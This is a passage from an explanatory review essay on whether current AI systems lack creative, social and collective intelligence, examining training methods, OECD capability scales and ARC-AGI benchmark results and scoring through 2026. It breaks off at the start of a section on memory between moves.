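# The limits of current AI in creative, social and collective intelligence

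## What is said to be missing, and how to judge it

Some researchers think current AI systems still largely lack creative, social and collective intelligence. Creativity means producing something both new and valuable. Social intelligence means working out what others believe, want and intend, and dealing with them accordingly. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to achieve more than its best member could alone. The debate is mainly about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text and the core of most current AI systems.

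LLMs have advanced fastest on problems whose answers people can check. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the world finals of the leading university programming contest. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists both results. Based on evidence up to October 2025, it also lists areas where people still led, including continual learning, creativity, novel problems and social interaction in changing settings.

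### The claim at its strongest

The strongest version of the claim is about how AI systems improve, not about any particular model. A system gets better where its developers can give it a training signal. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check supplies that signal millions of times with little effort. Nobody has such a check for whether a research idea deserves a year's work, or whether a division of labour suits an organisation of a thousand people. The method will therefore keep raising scores where checks exist and leave the other abilities behind. Since real projects need both kinds of ability, the neglected ones will eventually limit how fast those projects progress.

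Hobbs and colleagues leave open a milder possibility, that AI could stay confined to narrow forms of reasoning, such as mathematics and structured coding, where solutions are easy to verify. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) draw on cognitive science in *Cognitive Dark Matter* to argue that progress concentrates in areas with rich training data and tests and stalls where these are limited. Some researchers go further and hold that intelligence itself develops through social life.

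The claim covers several abilities, and it may well hold for some but not others. Several concern learning: forming a general rule from a few cases (abstraction), finding out how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it (exploration), and carrying skill from one kind of task to another (transfer). Learning can itself improve through training on many tasks (meta-learning) or through experience after deployment (continual learning). Creative work involves two distinct abilities: having varied ideas, and turning ideas into discoveries by proposing and testing them. Social and collective abilities range from reading or persuading one person, through working in a small team, to organising thousands of agents.

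### How a current system is built

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) to make the actual continuation more probable. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power behind frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, but its objective is imitation. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions, partly with people's ratings of its answers.

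The next method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which trains a model using automatic checks of correctness, such as software tests. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the kinds of attempts that pass the check more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can find approaches that no person wrote down. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose reinforcement learning led to moves that commentators called creative. Reinforcement learning has therefore produced some of the creativity it is said to neglect, though in a game with a clear winner.

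The difference between checkable and uncheckable work is also less sharp than it would have to be for the strong claim to hold. When the task is a story or a negotiation, human raters or a second model can judge the result in place of an automatic check. Their judgments are noisy and expensive, and a model can learn to score better without doing the job better, but they still provide some signal.

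Reasoning models apply the training in use by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This lets them try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, but it takes more computing per question. Developers began to scale this deliberately with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Hobbs and colleagues report that the gains appear to generalise less well than those from pretraining, and that it is uncertain how far the approach will extend to other forms of reasoning.

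Last, developers put the model inside a harness, which is software that supplies its tools, its memory and the format of its inputs. When the model writes a request, for instance to run a program, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A model that works in such a loop is an agent. When the record of its work no longer fits in the model's input, the harness also determines what stays in.

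A test score therefore measures the model and its harness together. Suppose a model solves 30% of programming problems in a single attempt. A second harness allows five attempts and uses a reliable test to pick out a correct one. If the attempts are independent, the score rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Simpler choices also affect scores. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) point out in their survey of AI tests, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, that top scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a once-standard set of reasoning tasks, depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on whether the model writes out its steps.

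### From a failed test to a limit

People in this debate often confuse four claims: that a model failed a test, that the system lacks the ability, that the method cannot acquire it, and that the gap holds back something that matters. A small experiment by Mineault and colleagues shows how these claims differ. They asked three models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to write a web application with three chess positions, each winnable in one move, and ran every query ten times. The models could produce a board with draggable pieces but could not reliably complete the task, most often because the positions were invalid. In separate sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they gave the agent repeated feedback. It kept to its failing strategy, although it had already imported chess software that could have checked the positions.

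The claim that a model failed a test needs the least evidence. It requires the model's version, the date, the test harness, the number of runs, sound scoring and, ideally, results from people tested under the same conditions. The chess experiment supplies most of this but has no human comparison group. It supports a claim about three models that their developers have since replaced, and Mineault and colleagues expected that the fault might disappear in later models.

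To show that a system lacks an ability, researchers need a range of tests that all require the ability but differ in everything else. They also need to try seriously to elicit it with better prompts, tools and more computing. Mineault and colleagues attribute the chess failure to weak metacognition (monitoring one's own performance and correcting course) and low cognitive flexibility (changing strategy when feedback demands it). This explanation is plausible, but one task is not enough to establish it. A harness that automatically ran the legality check after every attempt would very probably fix the failure without improving the model's own self-monitoring. Success can also mislead, because models often exploit statistical shortcuts in a test's format, as Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj stress.

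The claim that the method cannot acquire the ability is much harder to establish. It requires an argument that identifies the obstacle, and evidence that systems keep failing as models grow and training changes. It would be refuted if a system built the same way later succeeded, even once.

The nearest thing to such a record in *Cognitive Dark Matter* is an analysis of long tasks. It uses data from METR, an organisation that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is t₅₀, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is t₈₀. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, success would decay exponentially with task length, and t₈₀/t₅₀ would equal ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit that value. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos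 of 2026, and about 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means a longer tail of success on long tasks, as t₅₀ is about five times t₈₀ for these later models and about 25 times t₈₀ for people.

Between GPT-4 and Mythos, t₅₀ rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio stayed the same. This is real evidence of a limitation that scale alone has not changed, but it does not show that nothing can change it. The human curve rests on two points, and the models' ratio did improve once, with GPT-4, which Mineault and colleagues tentatively credit to the expansion of training after pretraining. They do not claim that the method has reached its limit. They propose keeping today's architectures and adding new data: estimates of hidden mental states from cognitive models, records of how people work through a problem (eye movements, thinking aloud), and brain recordings paired with behaviour. Their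 first milestone would be about 500 hours of recordings, but whether such data would help is untested.

Any list of AI's limitations, the UK AI Security Institute's included, needs sorting by these four statements before it says much about the future.

### When a gap becomes a bottleneck

Whether a gap holds back something that matters depends on the work as much as on the AI. A bottleneck is the part of a process that holds back the output of the whole, and a formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives its effect on speed. Let a job take one unit of time. AI makes a share p of that time run s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The new duration is (1 − p) for the untouched part plus p/s for the accelerated part, so

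speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 90% of a job 100 times faster (p = 0.9, s = 100), the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 units of time, so the whole job runs about 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the speedup would only rise to 10. If AI could instead do 99% of the job at the hundredfold speed, the speedup would be about 50. The abilities needed for the last tenth can therefore matter a great deal to someone who expects AI to transform research or whole firms.

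The formula assumes that the parts run one after the other and that the slow part stays as slow as before. Real work often breaks these assumptions. If people must spend an extra 5% of the original time checking the AI's output, the speed-up in the example falls from 9.2 to 6.3. The slow part can also shrink. A laboratory with very cheap experiments, for example, may run a hundred of them where it once relied on one scientist's judgement of which was worth running. Even if people still do the remaining tenth of the work, the whole process is about nine times as fast. To show that a missing ability is a bottleneck, a researcher has to measure how much time the work that needs it takes in the actual process, and check whether people or a different way of working can fill in.

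Evidence of that kind is scarce. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper that compares AI's rated capabilities with the requirements of occupations, finds AI closest to the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from those of jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. That fits the claim, but the distance between two ratings does not give the share p. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* adds that many jobs require only abilities at the lower end of its scales, so a gap that is decisive in one occupation may not matter in another.

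### What developers test

If progress follows measurement, the tests that developers choose to publish matter a good deal. Mineault and colleagues examined the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which between them reported 37 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They sorted the benchmarks by a scheme that divides mental functions into three tiers according to how far AI has come with them:

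- Tier 1, where AI performs well: language comprehension and production, visual perception, face recognition.
- Tier 2, with partial progress: planning, logical reasoning, decision-making, working memory.
- Tier 3, which AI research has rarely explored: cognitive flexibility, inhibitory control, social reasoning and theory of mind, empathy, emotional intelligence, self-reflection, lifelong learning.

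Each benchmark was assigned the highest tier it tests, and nearly all were in tier 2. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires cognitive flexibility because its puzzles follow rules the model has never seen, and τ²-bench, which places a model in customer support and requires theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. None of the benchmarks stopped at tier 1, although several of the tests published with GPT-4 in 2023 had.

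The thin coverage looks real, and the sorting rule may understate it, because a single tier-3 element was enough to place a whole benchmark in that tier. But part of the result follows from the definitions. If the top tier consists of functions that AI research has rarely explored, AI benchmarks will rarely test them. GPT-5.2 did the sorting, and Mineault and colleagues repeated it 50 times, which can show that the labels were stable but not that they were right. Launch documents also leave out developers' private tests and most academic tests. Models may be weak at the abilities that are rarely tested, or their performance may be unknown.

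### The OECD's two scales

The OECD tried to fill such gaps with its AI Capability Indicators, released as a trial version in June 2025. They rate AI against human abilities in nine domains, on scales from 1 (long solved) to 5 (all aspects of the human ability). Shortened versions of the scales for social interaction and creativity follow.

| Level | Social interaction | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
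| 1 | Gives scripted responses; detects that somebody is present | Makes useful imitations, such as a recipe with one ingredient replaced |
| 2 | Recognises individuals; detects emotion from tone; applies past encounters to recurring problems | Makes useful and new things, such as a story that blends genres |
| 3 | Infers intentions; reads body language; copes with simple groups | Also surprises, as with an unexpected winning strategy in a video game |
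| 4 | Understands motives and roles in a group; judges when to interrupt | Fits its work to the occasion as ordinary people do, as in a wedding speech |
| 5 | Fits into any social setting and anticipates difficulties | Chooses its own goals and matches world-class creators |
| Rating, November 2024 | 2 | 3, but LLMs typically 2 |

The OECD's ratings of 3 for creativity and 2 for social interaction do not really show that AI is further along in creativity. The 3 is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* calls LLMs typical level-2 systems in creativity, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, was also at level 2 in social interaction. The two scales also have no common unit, so a 2 on one cannot be equated with a 2 on the other. The OECD's experts placed past achievements on the lower levels and unsolved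 problems on the upper ones, and the OECD concedes that this is indirectly why every domain was rated 2 or 3.

Another difficulty with the social scale is that embodiment is one of its seven dimensions. GPT-4o was rated low partly because it had no body, which has little bearing on whether a model can negotiate by e-mail. The commentary also describes GPT-4o's social memory as strong and, a few lines later, AI's social memory as limited. The creativity scale ranks a humorous and personal wedding speech above a surprising strategy in a game. That order of difficulty looks doubtful for systems trained mostly on text.

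The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments, so their ratings rely on expert judgement. Those ratings date from late 2024, before most reasoning models, and the only such model the experts considered was an early preview of o1. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD that February, still used the 2024 ratings. Collective intelligence has no rating because none of the framework's nine domains covers it, and the OECD lists multi-agent systems among the things the framework does not yet take into account.

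## Abstraction from a few examples

Abstraction, unlike creativity and social interaction, has a formal test with years of scores. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new input and get every cell right. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC-AGI-2* (2026) that every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one.

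Chollet built the test around a definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) summarises his formal definition as the speed of learning new tasks, given limited experience and innate prior knowledge, so a score alone doesn't settle how intelligent a system is. If a person solves a puzzle from three examples and a program solves it after practising on a million similar ones, they have the same skill, but the person needed far less experience to get it. To keep the comparison fair, the puzzles require only ideas that children typically have before age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

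### A puzzle with two answers

In a puzzle much smaller than the real ones, each input is a row of three coloured cells and each output is a single cell. In one example, blue, yellow, magenta becomes yellow. In the other, red, green, maroon becomes green. The test input is orange, red, grey. Most people would probably answer red, because the output was the middle cell in both examples.

LLMs usually receive the colours as digits, so the examples become 1 4 6 → 4 and 2 3 9 → 3, and the test input becomes 7 2 5. With digits, the rule "output the second-smallest number" also fits both examples, but it gives 5 (grey) for the test input, which is wrong.

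Models sometimes produce rules that fit the examples but miss the intended concept. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested several models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles. One puzzle asked the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule worked on every example but failed on the test. In a puzzle that asked for the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers and happened to get the right answer.

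### Choosing a rule by compression

Something other than fit has to decide between rules that both fit. A common answer is to prefer the rule that gives the shortest complete description of the examples. If R is the rule, D the example outputs and L length in bits, the solver minimises

L(R) + L(D | R),

where L(D | R) is whatever it still has to write down about the outputs once it has the rule. Minimising this sum is the same as choosing the most probable rule, if each rule starts with a probability of 2^(−L(R)).

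Suppose rules are built from 32 operations. Naming an operation takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and naming one of ten colours takes about 3.3. The rule "copy the middle cell" takes 5 bits, and nothing else needs to be stored. "Sort the numbers, then take the second" takes 10. Storing the two outputs without a rule takes 6.6 bits, so the middle-cell rule is the best option and the sorting rule is worse than memorising. With four examples, storing the outputs would take 13.3 bits, and both rules would be better than memorising.

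The second term also helps when the examples contain mistakes, because a simple rule plus a note about one wrong cell is shorter than a complicated rule that covers every cell. Chollet and Knoop's team found wrong cells in a few ARC-AGI-2 demonstrations, and their human testers ignored the errors.

But the answer depends on the list of operations. If "take the median" is one of the 32, the rival rule also takes 5 bits to encode, and compression gives no reason to prefer either rule. Compression favors the human answer only if the solver's basic operations resemble the ones people use, which is why the assumed prior knowledge matters so much.

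### How programs solve the puzzles

The oldest method is search over hand-written operations. Programmers write a library of steps, such as rotating a grid or cropping it to its largest object. A search algorithm tries combinations of these steps, keeps those that reproduce every demonstration, and runs one on the test input. The number of combinations grows exponentially with program length, so 100 operations allow a million three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) revived the approach with AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot evolves candidate programs, favors those that compress the examples best, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. The paper reports a score of 13.3% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30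 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

Test-time training instead adjusts a neural network separately for each puzzle. The developers start with a network that has already trained on many puzzles, and treat the new puzzle's three demonstrations as a tiny training set, which they enlarge by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids. Training then adjusts the network's parameters until the network reproduces the demonstrations, after which it predicts the test output. Some systems also make predictions from several altered views of the puzzle, undo the alterations and choose the answer with the most support.

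By recolouring puzzles, the developers add data and also, in effect, train the network to ignore the numerical values of colours. In the three-cell puzzle, recolouring shuffles the digits, which breaks the second-smallest rule but leaves the middle-cell rule intact.

Reasoning models write out guesses about the rule, test them against the demonstrations and revise them, all without changing their parameters. The amount they write varies enormously. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short fragments of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's setting for longer reasoning, used 138,000.

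A harness can also run a model in a loop. The model writes a candidate rule as a program or in plain language, the harness tests it on the demonstrations, and the model uses the errors to revise it. A harness of this kind by the developer Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) combines test-time training with an agent that may check its work twice. The agent gets another repair turn if no program fits all the demonstrations but at least one fits some of them.

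Checking cannot distinguish between rules that fit every demonstration, however much computing is used. Both rules for the three-cell puzzle pass every check, so the loop can only select between them if the model is already biased toward one.

### Scores and costs from 2019 to 2026

Scores barely rose between 2020 and early 2024. Developers scaled up LLMs by a factor of more than 10,000 in that time, yet the best result on ARC-AGI-1 reached only about 34%. Test-time training and reasoning models then raised scores much further within months. The table draws on Chollet and Knoop's two papers, on the 2025 results from ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the tests, and on Vahdati and colleagues' survey of 82 approaches. Costs are per puzzle.

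| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, program search | 20% | 1.6% (tested in 2025) |
| 2024 | ARChitects, test-time training | 53.5% | 2.5% (tested in 2025) |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76% ($200); 88% ($20,000) | – |
| May 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, test-time training | – | 24% ($0.20) |
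| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% ($2.20) |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% ($1.88) | 68.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Competition entries had to run within tight computing limits on private puzzles, while commercial models were tested on a semi-private set that had passed through their developers' servers.

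The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 because the original had serious flaws. Entries to the 2020 competition, mostly variants of brute-force search, together solved 49% of its private puzzles. Organisers also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them, and entrants could learn a little about the puzzles from each score. The new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.

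Vahdati and colleagues find that all types of system score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and infer that these systems are fundamentally limited in how they combine rules. Their figures for the newest models don't fit this account well. In May 2025, o3 scored 53% on the first test and 3% on the second, but in February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% and 85%. They object that leading models close the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more, but Deep Think's cost per puzzle less than doubled.

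How far costs have fallen on ARC-AGI-1 depends on which o3 figure is used as the starting point. The survey reports a 390-fold fall in a year, from $4,500 per puzzle for o3 to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and attributes much of it to running fewer attempts in parallel. The fall would be about 1,700-fold from Chollet and Knoop's estimate of $20,000 for the o3 preview's high setting, but only 17-fold from the $200 setting, which scored 76%.

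### What people score

The 100% human score that many comparisons give for these tests is the score of a group. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested 407 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them could solve, which guarantees the group a score of 100%. Individuals solved 66% of the test grids they attempted in the final evaluation sets, and a successful solution took a median of 2.2 minutes across all the puzzles tested. The best models of February 2026 had therefore overtaken the average participant but not the group.

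The human figures for ARC-AGI-1 are less certain. Two people who checked its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Vahdati and colleagues put the average online worker's score on the public evaluation puzzles at 77%, while Beger and colleagues put it at 64%, although both cite research by the same New York University group.

### Small specialised models

Networks thousands of times smaller than an LLM have produced some of the most surprising results. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no prior training. It starts each puzzle from random values and spends about 20 minutes minimising the length of the puzzle's description, using ordinary neural-network training instead of a search through programs. This method applies the compression principle almost literally, and it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters,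 keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes and revises both up to 16 times. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026) describes a transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) with 75 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for colours and four for structure, and each cell carries its grid coordinates. Training the model to predict four symbols ahead instead of one raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 from about 70% to 76%, with two attempts per puzzle. Training and testing together took just over four hours on a single chip. On ARC-AGI-2, the model scored about 17%, and a group of eight such models reached about 22%.

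These are the company's own figures on public puzzles, which on ARC-AGI-1 have generally been easier than the private ones. The model had also trained on the demonstrations for the test puzzles, though not on their answers. This is legitimate, since every solver sees the demonstrations, but it makes the network specialized for those puzzles. The result still shows that much of ARC-AGI-1 can be solved without broad knowledge or a large model.

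It is less informative about efficiency in Chollet's sense. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for ConceptARC-style puzzles and trained an 18-million-parameter network on 1,600 new ones. The network got 18% of the test grids right with three demonstrations per puzzle and 77% with 24, a higher score than any of the open reasoning models they tested. It could learn most of the rules, but it needed several times as many examples as the puzzles normally provide.

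### Practice in place of abstraction

The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that high scores on its first two tests show abstraction. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the foundation's interactive successor test, describes how a developer could get around them. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program verifies the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles cover so much of the range of possible puzzles that any private test puzzle is similar to one of them. Keeping test puzzles private protects against memorised answers, but it doesn't protect against this kind of training if the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones.

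The Foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. Its main evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. Its training data clearly included ARC material, but this doesn't show that it was trained on synthetic puzzles, since it could have learned the colours from public web pages. The Foundation admits that it doesn't know how much such training raises scores.

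Beger and colleagues roughly measured a related effect by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which doesn't change the rules, and running GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation puzzles. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The familiar format evidently helped, though the model kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score without it. This was a preliminary test of one model, and unfamiliar symbols may be harder to process for reasons unrelated to ARC. The test also doesn't measure how much practice on similar rules helped, because that practice could carry over to the new symbols.

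Even if the Foundation is right, a model can still form abstractions through dense practice. If it extracts general operations from a million puzzles and recombines them correctly in a new one, it has formed a rule that applies to new cases. It fails Chollet's standard because it needed so much experience, but that may not matter to a user who only wants the right rule.

### The intended rule or a shortcut

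To check directly whether models find the intended rule, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rule along with each answer on ConceptARC's 480 test grids. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had reported that GPT-4 still did much worse than people on ConceptARC. Two years later o3, with text input and programming tools, got 76% of the grids right, and people got 73%.

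About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to judge. Leaving those out raises it to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's, but that seems very unlikely.

A bigger problem is that people saw coloured pictures while the models read digits. People couldn't have used a shortcut based on colour numbers because they never saw the numbers, and nobody has tested them on the digit version. When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but they found the intended rule more often than their answers suggested. For example, o3 stated the rule for 40% of the grids but drew only 29% of the grids correctly.

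*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is the closest follow-up on newer models. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to use its rule in five other ways: write it as a program, recognise valid examples, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles but passed all five additional tests on only 21–58%.

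Much of that drop may come from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Models also often contradicted a rule they had themselves written correctly as a program, which is more telling. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five tests in only 1–8% of cases, but the human check on those puzzles used members of the research team and covered only the ordinary task.

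Mondorf and colleagues found similar inconsistency when they gave open models ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%. Solving some grids but not others may mean the model had only part of the rule, or that it had the full rule but made mistakes while drawing. A solver that has the full rule and draws 90% of grids correctly would complete all ten only 35% of the time.

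They also examined the network's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations. They measured how often two puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than two that didn't. Chance would give 50%, and the model reached 73%. It still reached 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so visual resemblance explains little of the effect. Grouping puzzles by broader concepts such as "inside and outside" gave a weaker result of 64.5%. The model seems to represent operations in a general form, but nobody has yet altered those representations to see whether its answers change.

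## Exploration of unfamiliar environments

In the three-cell puzzle, two rules fitted both examples and the solver had no way to get a third example. In an environment that responds to actions, the solver can make its own examples. If two rules predict different results for the same move, it can try the move and drop the rule that fails. But it must decide which moves are worth trying, since every move uses time or other resources.

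ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests exploration of unfamiliar environments with 135 small games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

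### Four tasks in one game

The Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, divides the work into exploring, modelling, setting a goal and planning. LS20, one of the public games, requires all four. The player carries a symbol across a board and must change it to match a target before running out of energy.

Exploring starts with pressing keys to see what moves. Suppose a symbol turns when the player touches a marker. Each touch might turn the symbol a little further, or it might set the symbol to one fixed position. Touching the marker again will show which explanation is right, but walking around the board won't. At best, each experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, so three experiments can single out one of eight.

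Modelling means turning such observations into rules that also cover new situations. LS20 has stations that restore energy, but each works only once. A player who assumes they can be reused won't discover the mistake until returning to a used one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes this kind of error in models from spring 2026, which often identified what an action did but missed the general rule. They also mistook the games for games from their training data, and sometimes beat a level without learning how the game worked.

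The player must also work out the goal. The only sign of success is that the next level starts, so the player has to guess from the layout that the symbol and the target should match. This is closer to inferring a designer's intention than to choosing one's own purpose.

The player then has to plan a route that turns the symbol the right number of times, reaches a station before the energy runs out and ends at the target. In a later level the marker moves, so timing matters too. Random play beats LS20's first level once in 355 tries. The Foundation accepts that rate for an introductory level, but its limit for other levels is once in 10,000.

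### How the scoring works

The score, relative human action efficiency, depends on how many actions a player needs and ignores how much it thinks. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took to complete it, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An unfinished level scores 0. Because the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions is squared, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

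For example, an agent might complete only the first three levels of a six-level game whose level weights add up to 21. The human baselines for those three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and the agent takes 10, 40 and 30, so its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1. The weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 = 4.5, so the game score is 4.5/21, or 21.4%. The highest possible score for completing only those three levels is 6/21, or 28.6%.

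The paper gives two different caps on a level's score. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 1.32, but the accompanying text puts the maximum at 1.15. If the agent had finished the first level in 5 actions, its game score would be 23.0% under the formula and 22.1% under the text. A completed game can't score more than 100% under either.

The rules also changed soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the March version, which took the second-best of ten first-time players as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 1. In April, the Foundation switched to the upper-median player among those who completed the level, for instance the third-best of five, and raised the cap to 1.15. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led under the March rules with 0.37%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with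 0.25%. In the revised table, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini with 0.40%. All later official scores came after the revision, so they presumably use the April rules.

These first scores are very low. A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, at the human pace, earns 1/21 of that game's points. Doing so in about six of the 55 semi-private games, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models, would give an overall score of 0.50%.

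The Foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two of ten testers finished each game, so it again describes a group. Alberto, in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Unfinished levels count as zero, and the squaring in the scoring formula lowers scores for slow play.

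### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Successive models scored as follows on the semi-private games. The May to July figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7*, Alberto, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
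| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Late May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The 10 November 2026 version of AnotherWrapper's unofficial table, *ARC-AGI* (2026), repeats Astra's 99.9% score and lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 10.4%. So one model's near-perfect score doesn't mean that current models in general can explore unfamiliar environments.

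Practice may explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The article also notes that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Astra could also have been trained on similar games. The Foundation made such training harder than in its earlier tests, because the private games share few mechanics with the public ones, but it can't inspect what the companies trained on.

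### Memory between moves

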